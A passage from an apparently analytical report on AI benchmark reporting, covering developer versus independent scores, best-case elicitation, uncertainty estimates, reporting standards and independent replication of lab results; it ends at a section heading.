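No study from 2026 seems to have compared developers' and independent scores on agentic benchmarks as systematically as Epoch did on GPQA. The individual cases go both ways:

| Model and benchmark | Developer's score | Independent score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 76.3% | 68% | +8.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 52.3% | 51.8% | +0.5 |
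| Claude Opus 5, Terminal-Bench-Science | 29.0% | 30.0% | −1.0 |
| Claude Fable 5, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 42.0% | 44.5% | −2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, DeepSWE | 68.8% | 74.0% | −5.2 |

The GPT-5.1 scores come from a blog post, gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which attributes the difference to Epoch's harness. The other four rows are all from Anthropic, so the table can't support a general claim about developers. Anthropic's Toolathlon scores for two models were 3 to 4 points above the leaderboard's and would add two more positive differences.

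A positive difference can mean that the outside evaluator's score is too low rather than that the developer's is too high. Technical faults usually lower a score, unless they leak the answers, and an outside evaluator's setup can also limit a model's performance. Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified scores rose after its February 2026 upgrade, which suggests that its earlier scores understated what the models could do.

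The clearest evidence that published scores tend to be high comes from embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compares developers' published scores with the scores the same models get under a range of plausible instructions. Most published scores were above the median for that model, whereas only about half would be if developers had picked an instruction at random. The study calls this "prompt hacking" but stresses that it can happen without intent to cheat, because a developer may report the score from the instruction that worked best during development.

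It is unclear how far this carries over to agents. Embedding models depend on instructions differently than agents do, and the median instruction is a debatable baseline, since a customer who uses the developer's recommended wording would get the published score. But agentic benchmarks give developers many more choices than the wording of one instruction, so the same habit could raise scores more.

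### Whether readers can find the setting

The audit also found that 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agentic benchmarks, Reuel and colleagues also looked for the evaluation plan and its limits, and found neither in any entry. For 180 pairs reported by both the developer and an outsider, the developers' entries contained none of the basic details, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

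Some developers do publish their settings. Anthropic's document for Fable 5.1, for example, gives the effort level, the number of attempts and usually the harness. The audit could count only the details in its database, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that a field may be empty because nobody captured the information. The basic details also exclude reasoning effort, which often matters more than temperature for current models.

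But many readers look at leaderboards and comparison sites. If a developer states a setting in a long document and it is left out when someone copies the score, those readers never see it. Launch pages can also be sparse. Marie complained of the September 2026 launches that companies often publish results "with very little information about the exact setup".

Independent checks are also scarcer on agentic benchmarks, where settings matter most. The developer was the only one to report a score in 15.1% of cases for these benchmarks, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

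### The defence of best-case scores

A defender of best-case scores can accept all of this and still argue that they are useful for showing whether a model can do something at all. If a model proves an open conjecture and a computer checks the proof, the proof is correct regardless of how much the attempt cost or how many earlier attempts failed. An average over ordinary attempts could hide that result completely.

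Best-case scores can also show what will soon be cheap. In December 2024, o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated cost of $4,560 per task. In 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 89% on that benchmark, and its run on the harder ARC-AGI-2 cost $0.04 per task. The o3 score was therefore a good preview of what ordinary models would do within two years, but it overstated the performance of the o3 that customers could buy in April 2025, which scored only 53% at medium effort.

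There is also no neutral "ordinary" setting to report instead. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of language-teaching tasks, comes close by running nine models through standard cloud services with each provider's default configuration, to match what a business customer would get. But providers choose those defaults for their own reasons, including cost, and a model can look worse on its default than it would after one easy change to the settings. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), similarly notes that testing a model with a prompt that doesn't suit it reveals little about what it could do with a better one.

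These are good reasons to measure and publish best-case scores, but not to leave out the settings used to get them. The argument from falling costs depends on that information, because nobody can forecast when a result will become affordable without knowing what it cost. A score can be a valuable measurement and still mislead readers who see it without its cost or number of attempts. People still disagree about which score belongs in the headline. For a product announcement, the case for a score that customers can reproduce seems stronger, because most readers are deciding whether to use the product.

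### Under-elicitation in safety tests

The usual worry is that scores are too high, because customers waste money when a developer overstates a model's programming ability. In safety testing, the worry is that scores are too low. A developer that understates a model's ability to help with a cyberattack may release the model without the safeguards it needs.

Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 2% of attempts. A tester who makes 40 attempts has a 45% chance of seeing no successes and might report that the capability is absent. An attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success. Pass@k is often the realistic metric for attacks, because an attacker can usually tell whether one worked without an answer key.

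More attempts would fix that problem, but not a poor setup. After 40 straight failures, the usual 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 7%. That limit allows for bad luck under the tested settings, but not for a confusing prompt, a budget that runs out halfway or a harness that discards the model's notes. These can matter a great deal, as the near-tripling of GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games showed.

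Refusals cause a similar error. When a model declines to write an attack, a grader may record a failure even though the model might have succeeded with a rephrased request or without safeguards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore asks evaluators to document whether safeguards were on and to justify the choice. It also recommends adjusting prompts to reduce refusals when the aim is to find the upper limit of a capability.

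Elicitation can also overstate a score. Reporting the best of many prompts tried on the same items has this effect, just as picking the best of many model variants does. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests splitting the items into three separate sets, with a handful for exploring, 70% to 80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% only for the final score. The final score is then noisier because it rests on fewer items. A quarter of GPQA Diamond is about 50 questions, and at a score of 85% the standard error on 50 questions is 5 points, twice that of the full set.

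Faulty grading can hide a capability even when the elicitation is good. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists reviewed questions, answer keys and model responses from six physics benchmarks. They found that most of the audited answers marked wrong reflected a faulty question, key or grader. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score over four attempts on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The corrected scores cover only the questions that the experts kept, so some of that rise may come from dropping flawed questions that the model had failed. These benchmarks don't test dangerous capabilities, but an error even half that size could matter in a test that does.

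There seems to be no publicly documented case of a developer missing a dangerous capability before release because of weak elicitation. That is only mildly reassuring, since a missed capability would stay unnoticed until someone found a better way to use the model. The risk is serious enough to justify best-case testing for safety. It also gives developers a reason to report how hard they tried to raise a score, because a low score is reassuring only if the tester made a real effort.

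### Whether rankings hold up better than scores

Even if best-case settings inflate every score, the order of the models might still be right. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes a similar case for older kinds of AI, arguing that rankings replicate to a surprising degree while absolute scores do not. He calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

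His evidence comes mostly from image recognition. Models that did better on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, also did better on other image collections. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot, designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size, and trained the important models of that period on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* describes a similar result from 2019, when Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models barely changed.

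Hardt doesn't think this stability extends to benchmarks that combine many tasks to rank language models. Adding a poor model to a combined ranking can change the order of the best ones. Developers also train these models on different data, so a weaker model may score higher because it has seen much more material that resembles the test. To correct for this, Hardt proposes giving every model the same additional training on the task before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found that benchmarks that otherwise contradict one another agree much better after this step. The method suits research on open models more than launch tables, because outsiders can't freely retrain most commercial models and because it measures a model's potential after training rather than the product on sale.

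Language-model rankings can stay the same when only the questions change. *L2-Bench* has a hard subset of 267 tasks on which each of the three best models scored below 80%. Scores on this subset were 12 to 15 points lower than on the full benchmark, but all nine models kept their ranks. However, the nine ranged from small models to leading ones, and each used the same configuration in both rankings.

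Best-case settings can change a ranking because each developer chooses its own. Lowering every score by 12 points preserves the order, but a setting that adds 10 points to one model and 2 to another can reverse it if the second model's true lead is less than 8 points. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, the order of the harnesses depends on the model, so there is no fixed correction to subtract. The top agents on SWE-bench Verified solve the same 285 of the 500 tasks and fail the same 51, which leaves only 164 tasks to separate them. The analysis supports sorting the leading entries into three tiers, or two under a stricter statistical test, but not ranking them individually.

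Running every model in one harness removes the developers' choices from the comparison. CAIS does this for SWE-bench Pro with Terminus-2, a simple harness that gives each model only a command line. The resulting ranking is easier to interpret than one in a launch table, but it is still specific to that harness. A model trained to work with other tools could rank higher in the product people use.

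## What reporting standards require

Suppose a developer announces that its new model, M, scored 82% on benchmark B. To interpret that score, a reader needs to know which items M answered, which version of the benchmark they came from, which version of M was tested, how many attempts it had, how much computation it used, which harness ran it and how uncertain the result is. Since 2025, government institutes and researchers have proposed several standards under which developers would report some or all of this information. Nearly all are voluntary, and the one backed by binding law covers safety tests rather than product launches.

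### Guidance from government institutes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's practices as voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently evaluate AI systems. The draft covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the tests, and analyse and report the results.

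Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers who study the reliability of AI agents, describes the reporting practices. Evaluators should quantify uncertainty, share the details of the evaluation, qualify their claims and consider publishing item-level results as well as averages. The draft also lists releasing transcripts, which record what a model did during a test, as an emerging practice. Item-level results would be especially useful for M, because anyone could use them to recalculate its score on a rival's subset or compare the two models question by question.

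The Princeton researchers thought the draft was too relaxed about repeated attempts. It treats the number of attempts per item mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while they would make several runs a basic requirement. They use five per task themselves. Their reason, similar to the case for pass^k, is that an average doesn't show whether a model fails the same tasks every time. They tested 14 models and found that accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had improved only marginally, though they call these findings preliminary.

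NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and does not seem to have published a final version. Its list of announcements from early December doesn't include one, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the January draft. The centre responsible has meanwhile changed its name and moved on to other documents. In July, NIST published a draft by Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, with templates for what developers tell the public. In November, it opened comments on another draft, SP 2400-801, about measuring how much "SI", or super intelligence, helps the people who use it (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

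The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on the January draft in its own guide for third-party evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the guide on 23 July, after the members met in Seoul.

The guide's most useful idea for headline scores is to distinguish comparable grading from comparable generation. Evaluators should always grade models with the same criteria and the same grader. Otherwise, a difference in scores may reflect only how strictly each answer was marked. Whether they should also generate the answers with identical prompts and settings depends on what they want to know. To find out what a model can do at its best, they may need to tailor the prompt to it.

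Under this rule, M's developer could use its own prompt and the highest reasoning effort in a fair comparison of best performance, as long as every rival model also got settings that suited it. The rule doesn't cover which comparison belongs in an announcement, so the developer has to tell readers whether 82% is meant to show M's best or ordinary performance.

The guide also recommends that evaluators report reasoning effort and uncertainty with their results, document the number of attempts and how they combined them, and give every edition of a test a version number. They should keep the model version, the hosting company, the exact code and the settings with the logs. Much of this advice asks evaluators to keep records but not to publish them, so they could follow that part and still publish only a percentage.

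The guide's scope excludes agentic tests. Many of its practices still apply to them, but it refers evaluators to other documents, including the NIST draft, for scaffolds and test environments. This is a large gap for anyone reading launch tables in 2026, because many of the scores come from agentic tests, where the harness can matter most.

The guide also suggests that evaluators compare early results with the developer's published score and investigate large discrepancies. This is a good way to catch a badly hosted model, but it could make the evaluators' scores less independent. If they look for bugs only when their score differs from the developer's, they will tend to miss bugs that make the two scores agree.

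*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes that all evaluators, including developers, state at least the purpose of a test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations and uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. A developer testing its own product has an obvious conflict, but readers can miss it when a chart doesn't show who ran the test.

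### Two kinds of accuracy

ISED also wants almost every evaluation to include a confidence interval. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. The interval is lopsided because there is less room for error above 83% than below it. These limits match a standard formula called the Wilson interval,

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ),

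with *p* = 0.83, *n* = 100 and *z* = 1.96. For 82% on 450 items, it gives 78% to 85%.

An interval is meaningful only if the evaluator says what quantity it estimates. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), published in final form in February 2026, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

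The two have different standard errors. Let *W* be the average variance between repeated attempts at the same item, and *V* the variance between items in the model's chance of success. With *n* items and *k* attempts at each, the standard errors are

√( *W*/*nk* ) for benchmark accuracy, and √( *V*/*n* + *W*/*nk* ) for generalised accuracy.

Suppose a model solves 80% of items with probability 0.95 and the other 20% with probability 0.30. Its average is 82%, *W* is 0.080 and *V* is 0.068. On 450 items, the standard errors are:

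| Attempts per item | Benchmark accuracy | Generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 5 | 0.6 points | 1.4 points |
| 20 | 0.3 points | 1.3 points |

The usual formula, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 1.8 points. NIST likewise found that this method works for generalised accuracy but makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide. More attempts shrink the first column towards zero, but the second never falls below 1.2 points, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark itself without good evidence that they would differ on similar questions.

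NIST also demonstrates a more elaborate method, the generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it assumes that a model's chance *q* of solving an item satisfies

log( *q*/(1 − *q*) ) = *a* − *d*,

where *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the item's difficulty. The evaluator estimates the abilities and treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. NIST applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that it often gave narrower intervals, at the price of more assumptions. It could also reveal things that an average hides. A group of models scored about 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments were logically valid. Their results on any one table question were consistent, while on a logic question they varied more from attempt to attempt.

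On a launch chart, stating what the standard error covers matters more than using the elaborate method. If the developer of M reports a standard error of 0.6 points without saying that it covers only those 450 items, readers who want to know how M does on similar work will think the score is more certain than it is.

### Shared formats for results

In addition to the guidance from NIST and its counterparts, researchers have built databases of what evaluators actually report. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common file format for evaluation results from any source. Each record describes one run in up to five blocks: who reported it, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, the results, and optionally the model's answers to individual items. By May 2026, contributors had added more than 200,000 results from 31 reporting formats.

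The project began partly because scores with the same label often differ. Evaluators had reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, on the multiple-choice test MMLU, because they used different evaluation harnesses. The database keeps both scores as valid records.

Even the name of a metric can be ambiguous. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Evaluators calculate it by dividing the model's total prediction error by the length of the text and taking the exponential of the result. The same predictions from Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, give a perplexity of 5.47 if evaluators count length in tokens and 8.79 if they count it in words.

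Some faults appear only in the item-level records, so a developer can fill in every settings field correctly and still miss them. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation suite. On one benchmark, their run used different examples from the official run, even though both followed the same procedure, because the order of the data had changed. On another, the official answers from Pythia, an open model, were blank and had received zero credit, while the rerun produced real answers.

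Ganhotra proposes the slogan "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for coding benchmarks, and there is a good argument for it. A list of settings describes what the evaluator meant to do, but outsiders need the model's answers and the grader's decisions to check whether the evaluator did it.

Reuel and colleagues build on that database with Evaluation Cards, the format behind their audit of published results. They reviewed 52 papers and collected 730 recommendations about evaluation practice. Their system traces each score through up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a named collection, a particular benchmark, a part of that benchmark, and a metric. For example, a score of 99.4% for GPT-5 on "MATH" is accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as listed by Artificial Analysis. For M, this path would show whether "benchmark B" meant the whole test or an easier related test with a similar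 name.

The cards also show whether basic settings are missing, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether reports conflict. They don't include grades or a pass mark. The software has to treat different names as the same model, which can erase differences between versions. If it merges gpt-4 in one source with gpt-4-0613, a dated version, in another, the record loses the information about which version was tested that would have exposed a case like Llama 4 Maverick.

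### Plans made before the test

A description of the final run cannot show how many other runs the developer discarded. Preregistration solves this by having evaluators write down their questions, items, settings and analysis before they collect results. PREP-Eval, a protocol that Carro, Burnell and colleagues drafted in 2025, would apply preregistration to AI evaluations. If the developer of M had registered one configuration in advance, readers would know that 82% was not the best of ten.

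Preregistration is still rare. Evaluation Cards have a field for a link to a preregistration, and Reuel and colleagues found it empty for all 635 benchmarks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers preregistration best practice. It also recommends a less demanding step, recording which settings evaluators tried and discarded, and why. A developer could publish that record with little effort, but it would be less convincing than a dated plan because outsiders could not tell whether the record was complete.

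STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its designers consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It includes sample passages and a three-page template for developers, and outsiders can use its criteria to judge whether a report contains enough detail. Such detail is especially useful in safety tests, where readers have to judge how hard the testers tried.

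### What binds a developer

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to an obligation. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it reflects the model rather than a fault in the test, externally valid if it holds under conditions outside the test, and reproducible if others can repeat it.

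Signing the code is voluntary and is one way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Batzner and colleagues note that the Act calls for reproducible risk assessments, but that evaluators still lack the standardised records to support them. The code's safety chapter covers severe, large-scale risks from the most capable models. If M's 82% is a programming score in a launch chart, Appendix 3 doesn't require the developer to print the number of attempts beside it.

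Other rules apply only to people who submit results to a particular project or leaderboard. Files contributed to Every Eval Ever must pass an automatic check, but few fields are required. A benchmark's operator can demand more, as ARC Prize does for its leaderboard.

The three most detailed proposals differ considerably in what they cover:

| Information | International Network | Every Eval Ever | Evaluation Cards |
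|---|---|---|---|
| Items used | How the evaluator divided the items | Optional file with every answer | The part of the benchmark |
| Benchmark version | A version number for each edition | Link to the source | Place within the benchmark family |
| Model version | Version and hosting company | Model name and hosting company | Standardised model name |
| Attempts | Number, and how they were combined | Number of answers generated | Metric, such as pass@1 |
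| Compute | Reasoning effort | Token limit and other settings | Token limit |
| Harness | Agent scaffolds out of scope | Tools and test environment, for agents | Harness and limits, for agents |
| Uncertainty | Standard error or interval | Standard error or interval | Ignored when flagging conflicts |

None of the three reporting standards makes cost a regular item alongside the score. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own format and want future versions to make cost easier to calculate. A token limit is a poor substitute because it shows how many tokens a model was allowed to use, not how many it used.

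### "82% on benchmark B", in full

A complete disclosure for the invented headline could fit in one paragraph:

> M-preview, an early version of M, scored 82% (standard error 1.8 points when generalizing to similar questions) on 450 of the 500 items in version 1 of benchmark B. We left out the 50 items that need internet access. The model answered each item 16 times at maximum reasoning effort, with a limit of 100,000 tokens per answer, and we submitted the most common answer. We used our own unreleased harness, after trying four prompts on separate practice items. This cost $9.60 per item. The released M scored 57% (standard error 2.2 points) on all 500 items of version 2, the current version, with one attempt per item at default effort in the public harness. This cost $0.25 per item.

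Suppose the developer also measured the steps between the two scores, changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Score after the change | Part of the distortion |
|---|---|---|
| None (the announced score) | 82% | |
| All 500 items instead of 450 | 79% | 3 points |
| Released M instead of M-preview | 76% | 3 points |
| One attempt instead of a vote among 16 | 70% | 6 points |
| Default effort instead of maximum | 65% | 5 points |
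| Public harness instead of the developer's | 61% | 4 points |
| Version 2 of the benchmark instead of version 1 | 57% | 4 points |

The steps add up to 25 points, so a reader who took 82% as the product's score in ordinary use would overestimate it by that much. Most of the fields show only that a distortion is possible. For example, a reader can't tell from "maximum reasoning effort" whether the setting added 5 points or none. The number of items is an exception, because it alone limits what the score on the full set could be. M-preview solved 369 of 450 items, so its score on all 500 had to be between 73.8% and 83.8%.

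Switching from M-preview to the released M lowered the score by 3 points, but the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the drop could be due to chance. The full 25-point gap has a standard error of about 2.9 points and is too large to be due to chance. The size of each step also depends on the order in which the changes are made. For example, voting might add more at default effort than at maximum effort. If so, lowering the effort first would give different numbers in both rows.

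The first and last of the seven scores are enough to show the size of the gap, so a developer doesn't need to publish the others. Readers can use the list of settings to see where the gap might come from. If there is room to add only one thing to the headline, the 57% would help most readers more than any description of how the developer got 82%.

The developer chose among the four prompts using separate practice items, so that choice could not have inflated the 82% by chance. The row-by-row table would not have shown such inflation.

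### Cost and secrecy

The paragraph would take the developer little work to write, since its staff chose the settings and its software probably logged them. Extra runs cost money. In the invented case, the announced run cost $4,320 and the run of the released model cost $125, so adding the second score would raise the total by about 3%. The single-attempt score for M-preview would cost nothing extra, because the developer already has 16 answers to every item and can average their results.

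Real agentic tests can be far more expensive. ARC Prize's cheapest run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost over $17,000. A company that sells such a model can presumably afford a second run, but a university team might not. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open which of its practices evaluators with little money should prioritize. ISED thinks the amount of disclosure should depend on a system's potential impact. That seems reasonable for extra runs but not for stating the settings, which takes a small team no more work than a large one.

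Leaving out details also shifts costs to anyone who has to rerun the evaluations. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a conservative figure that excludes agentic tests and repeated runs.

Developers may object that some settings are trade secrets, which is plausible for the text of a prompt or the code of a harness, but less so for the number of items, the benchmark version or the number of attempts. Token use is a borderline case because it might reveal something about how a model works, but programmers who pay by the token can measure it themselves once the model is on sale. A developer that wants to keep its harness secret can say that it used a private one and also report a score from a public harness.

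ISED gives three good reasons to keep some details private: they could include dangerous content, reveal methods for getting around safeguards, or expose test questions that could end up in training data. It doesn't list commercial secrecy, and it suggests giving more detail to trusted bodies than to the public. None of the three reasons would justify leaving out that M had 16 attempts.

### Empty forms and unread footnotes

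Voluntary forms have a poor record. On average across the 31 formats in Every Eval Ever, these are the shares of results that include each field:

| Field | Share filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source of the benchmark | 96% |
| Number of samples, for judging uncertainty | 30% |
| Hosting service | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Token limit | 23% |

Large sources tend to report less completely. When formats are not weighted equally, the hosting service is missing or marked unknown for 98% of results. Benchmarks are also thinly documented. The median benchmark in the Evaluation Cards collection had only 10.7% of the information the format has room for.

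Both projects reduce the work of reporting by accepting incomplete records and using software to convert existing logs automatically. Reuel and colleagues argue that long forms duplicate work and that evaluators have not filled them in. Conversion helps when a log contains the information, but it can't recover a setting that the developer never published, and a standard that accepts incomplete records gives the developer no reason to publish it. A few compulsory fields might therefore improve reporting more than a long optional list, particularly if leaderboards refused results without them. The number of items, the model version, the number of attempts and the effort level would be good fields to start with.

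The opposite worry is that developers will disclose everything, but in places where nobody looks. Evaluation Cards address this with a summary for readers who are not researchers. When the prompt field is empty, the summary reads, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The people interviewed were generally positive, and one said that the cards save a lot of time. But Reuel and colleagues have not yet systematically studied whether readers use the cards well, so it is too early to say whether such warnings change what people conclude from a score.

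More simply, a developer can put the important settings in the chart label. "82%, preview model, vote among 16" is short enough for a bar chart, and labels like this would have removed much of the confusion over Grok 3's launch chart.

### The risk of a fixed harness

Some people would go further and require every developer to use the same harness, which would remove one source of distortion but add another, because a harness can suit one model better than another. Batzner and colleagues cite CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Switching from the benchmark's own agent to Claude Code substantially raised the accuracy of one of two closely related models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and lowered the accuracy of the other. Requiring either harness would therefore understate what one of the models can do. ISED also warns that overly rigid rules could encourage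 developers to game the test. A developer could train its model to work well in the required harness without improving it in the products people use.

This is a strong objection to a compulsory harness, but not to compulsory disclosure. A developer can publish scores from both a common harness and the one its customers will use. If it can run only one, the choice should depend on what it claims. Claiming that a model is better than its rivals requires the common harness or a serious effort to find good settings for each rival, while claiming that the model can do a particular kind of work requires only a setup that customers can get.

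A reporting rule that covers only accuracy can hide differences in cost and speed between harnesses. On CocoaBench, a test of general digital assistants, GPT-5.4 was equally accurate in OpenAI's Codex and in a harness called OpenClaw, but Codex was cheaper and on average faster.

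## Independent replication of lab scores

An outsider can check a developer's score by rerunning the exact configuration, testing the released model under the same protocol as every other model, or testing it on items that developers have never seen. People call all three replication, but each checks something different. Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 on FrontierMath under its own protocol and got 10%. This showed that customers couldn't expect the 25% OpenAI had reported, but not whether OpenAI had really measured 25% in December.

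### What each check can detect

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | Invented scores, lucky runs, settings the developer left out | A setup that customers can't get, memorised answers |
| Released model, common protocol | The combined effect of a special model version, extra compute and a special harness | Which of these caused the gap, memorised answers |
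| Hidden items | Memorised answers, software tuned to the public items | The effect of effort or repeated attempts, if both tests use the same settings |

Rerunning a developer's exact configuration on one benchmark may not reveal that the developer published its best run. Suppose a developer runs a benchmark five times, the results vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, and it publishes the highest score. That score is 3.5 points too high on average. An outsider who repeats the configuration four times would see a gap of about that size, but the standard error of the difference is √(3² + 3²/4), or 3.4 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If both did the same on ten benchmarks, the average gap would have a standard error of only 1.1 points, and the selection would be obvious. But outsiders rarely have the prompts, harness and model version for even one such rerun.

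Hidden items can expose a harness that works only on familiar tasks. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games without instructions. Opus scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize made a similar point with its own "Human Intelligence Harness", which has as much human insight built in as possible. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the harness's score on the public games as 95.3%. Frontier models without such help scored below 1% on the official test when the benchmark launched.

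A lower score on hidden items may reflect overfitting, or those items may be harder. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives several early systems' scores on public and hidden tasks. A program that had won a 2020 contest scored 39% on the public tasks and 17% on the hidden ones. Claude 3.5's score also fell, from 21% to 14%, and GPT-4o's from 9% to 5%, so some of the winner's drop probably came from difficulty. Another entry scored 42% on the public tasks and 43% on the hidden ones.

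When ARC Prize verifies an outside submission, it now allows the public and hidden scores to differ by up to 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. It expects systems to do better on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games than on the public ones, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games and 13.3% on the public ones. A system could overfit to the public games by a fair amount and still stay within the 15-point limit.

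### How the main evaluators work

Epoch AI runs its own tests with the same documented settings for every model, and runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. For most of these tests, readers can open a log of every exchange with the model and see how the grader marked each answer. They have to solve a CAPTCHA first, which keeps bots from copying the questions into training data. For FrontierMath, the logs cover only the public problems. Epoch's website also collects scores from other sources, including developers' own reports, but its downloadable data keeps Epoch's runs in a separate table.

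ARC Prize launched ARC Prize Verified in November 2025 to certify scores on hidden tasks. It started the programme because self-reported scores came from different tasks and prompts, so readers couldn't compare them. Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, staff write a public configuration file for each new model, listing the model's name, reasoning levels and token limits, and open-source software runs the test.

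ARC Prize tests the commercial models on a "semi-private" set of tasks. It never publishes these tasks, but it has to send them to the companies' servers, so it requires the companies to agree not to keep them. It acknowledges that some may leak anyway and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It also watches the gap between public and hidden scores, since a narrowing gap can indicate leakage. This check stops working once a model scores close to 100% on both sets. ARC Prize uses a separate, fully private set for its competition.

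According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two people without special training solved each ARC-AGI-2 task in human testing. A model's low score on ARC-AGI-2 therefore can't be due to impossible tasks, as it could be on SWE-bench Verified.

ARC Prize lists each verified score with a cost based on retail prices. In late 2025, it listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 for $2.20 per task, and a system that the company Poetiq had built on Gemini 3 Pro at 54% for $30 per task. Poetiq's system scored about 16 points higher and cost almost 14 times as much per task.

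The policy limits spending to $10,000 per run, and ARC Prize uses a single run rather than an average. But all twelve of its GPT-6 Astra runs on ARC-AGI-3 exceeded that limit, and the most expensive cost nearly $50,000. In September, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still said it showed only systems below the limit. The November version of the policy mentions the Astra results and still says no run can exceed $10,000. Publishing the Astra results was more useful than leaving them out, but readers can't tell which other expensive systems would get the same exception.

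ARC Prize keeps self-reported scores off its verified leaderboard and lists them on its community leaderboard, with a warning that it can't vouch for them. Three entries there from July 2026 report scores between 99% and 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. A reader who mistook these for verified results would have thought the benchmark was solved two months before Astra.

Artificial Analysis gives every model the same instructions, without worked examples. It retries failed connections up to 30 times and doesn't publish results invalidated by persistent failures. In a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), its founders said they repeat tests until the combined index is accurate to within a point at 95% confidence. That margin covers only variation between runs.

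Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard marks the results that its team has reproduced, and lists the total cost, the number of runs and the range between the best and worst run. Readers can also download records of what each agent did. An early version of its SWE-bench Verified page listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 38.0% for $67, GPT-4o at 29.8% for $80 and o1-mini at 27.2% for $367. Of the three, o1-mini had the lowest score and by far the highest cost, which a chart of accuracy alone would not have shown. Each model had one run, so the page couldn't show a range.

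In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see. Some participants supply unpublished data and a task, while others submit models. NIST plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty and eventually to offer hundreds of tests. The programme started with three tests and results from one model. In its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, NIST lists the subjects as quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and cautions against expecting similar performance on other data. The programme is voluntary and doesn't yet check the benchmarks in the tables developers publish when they launch models.

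### Why an honest replication can come out low

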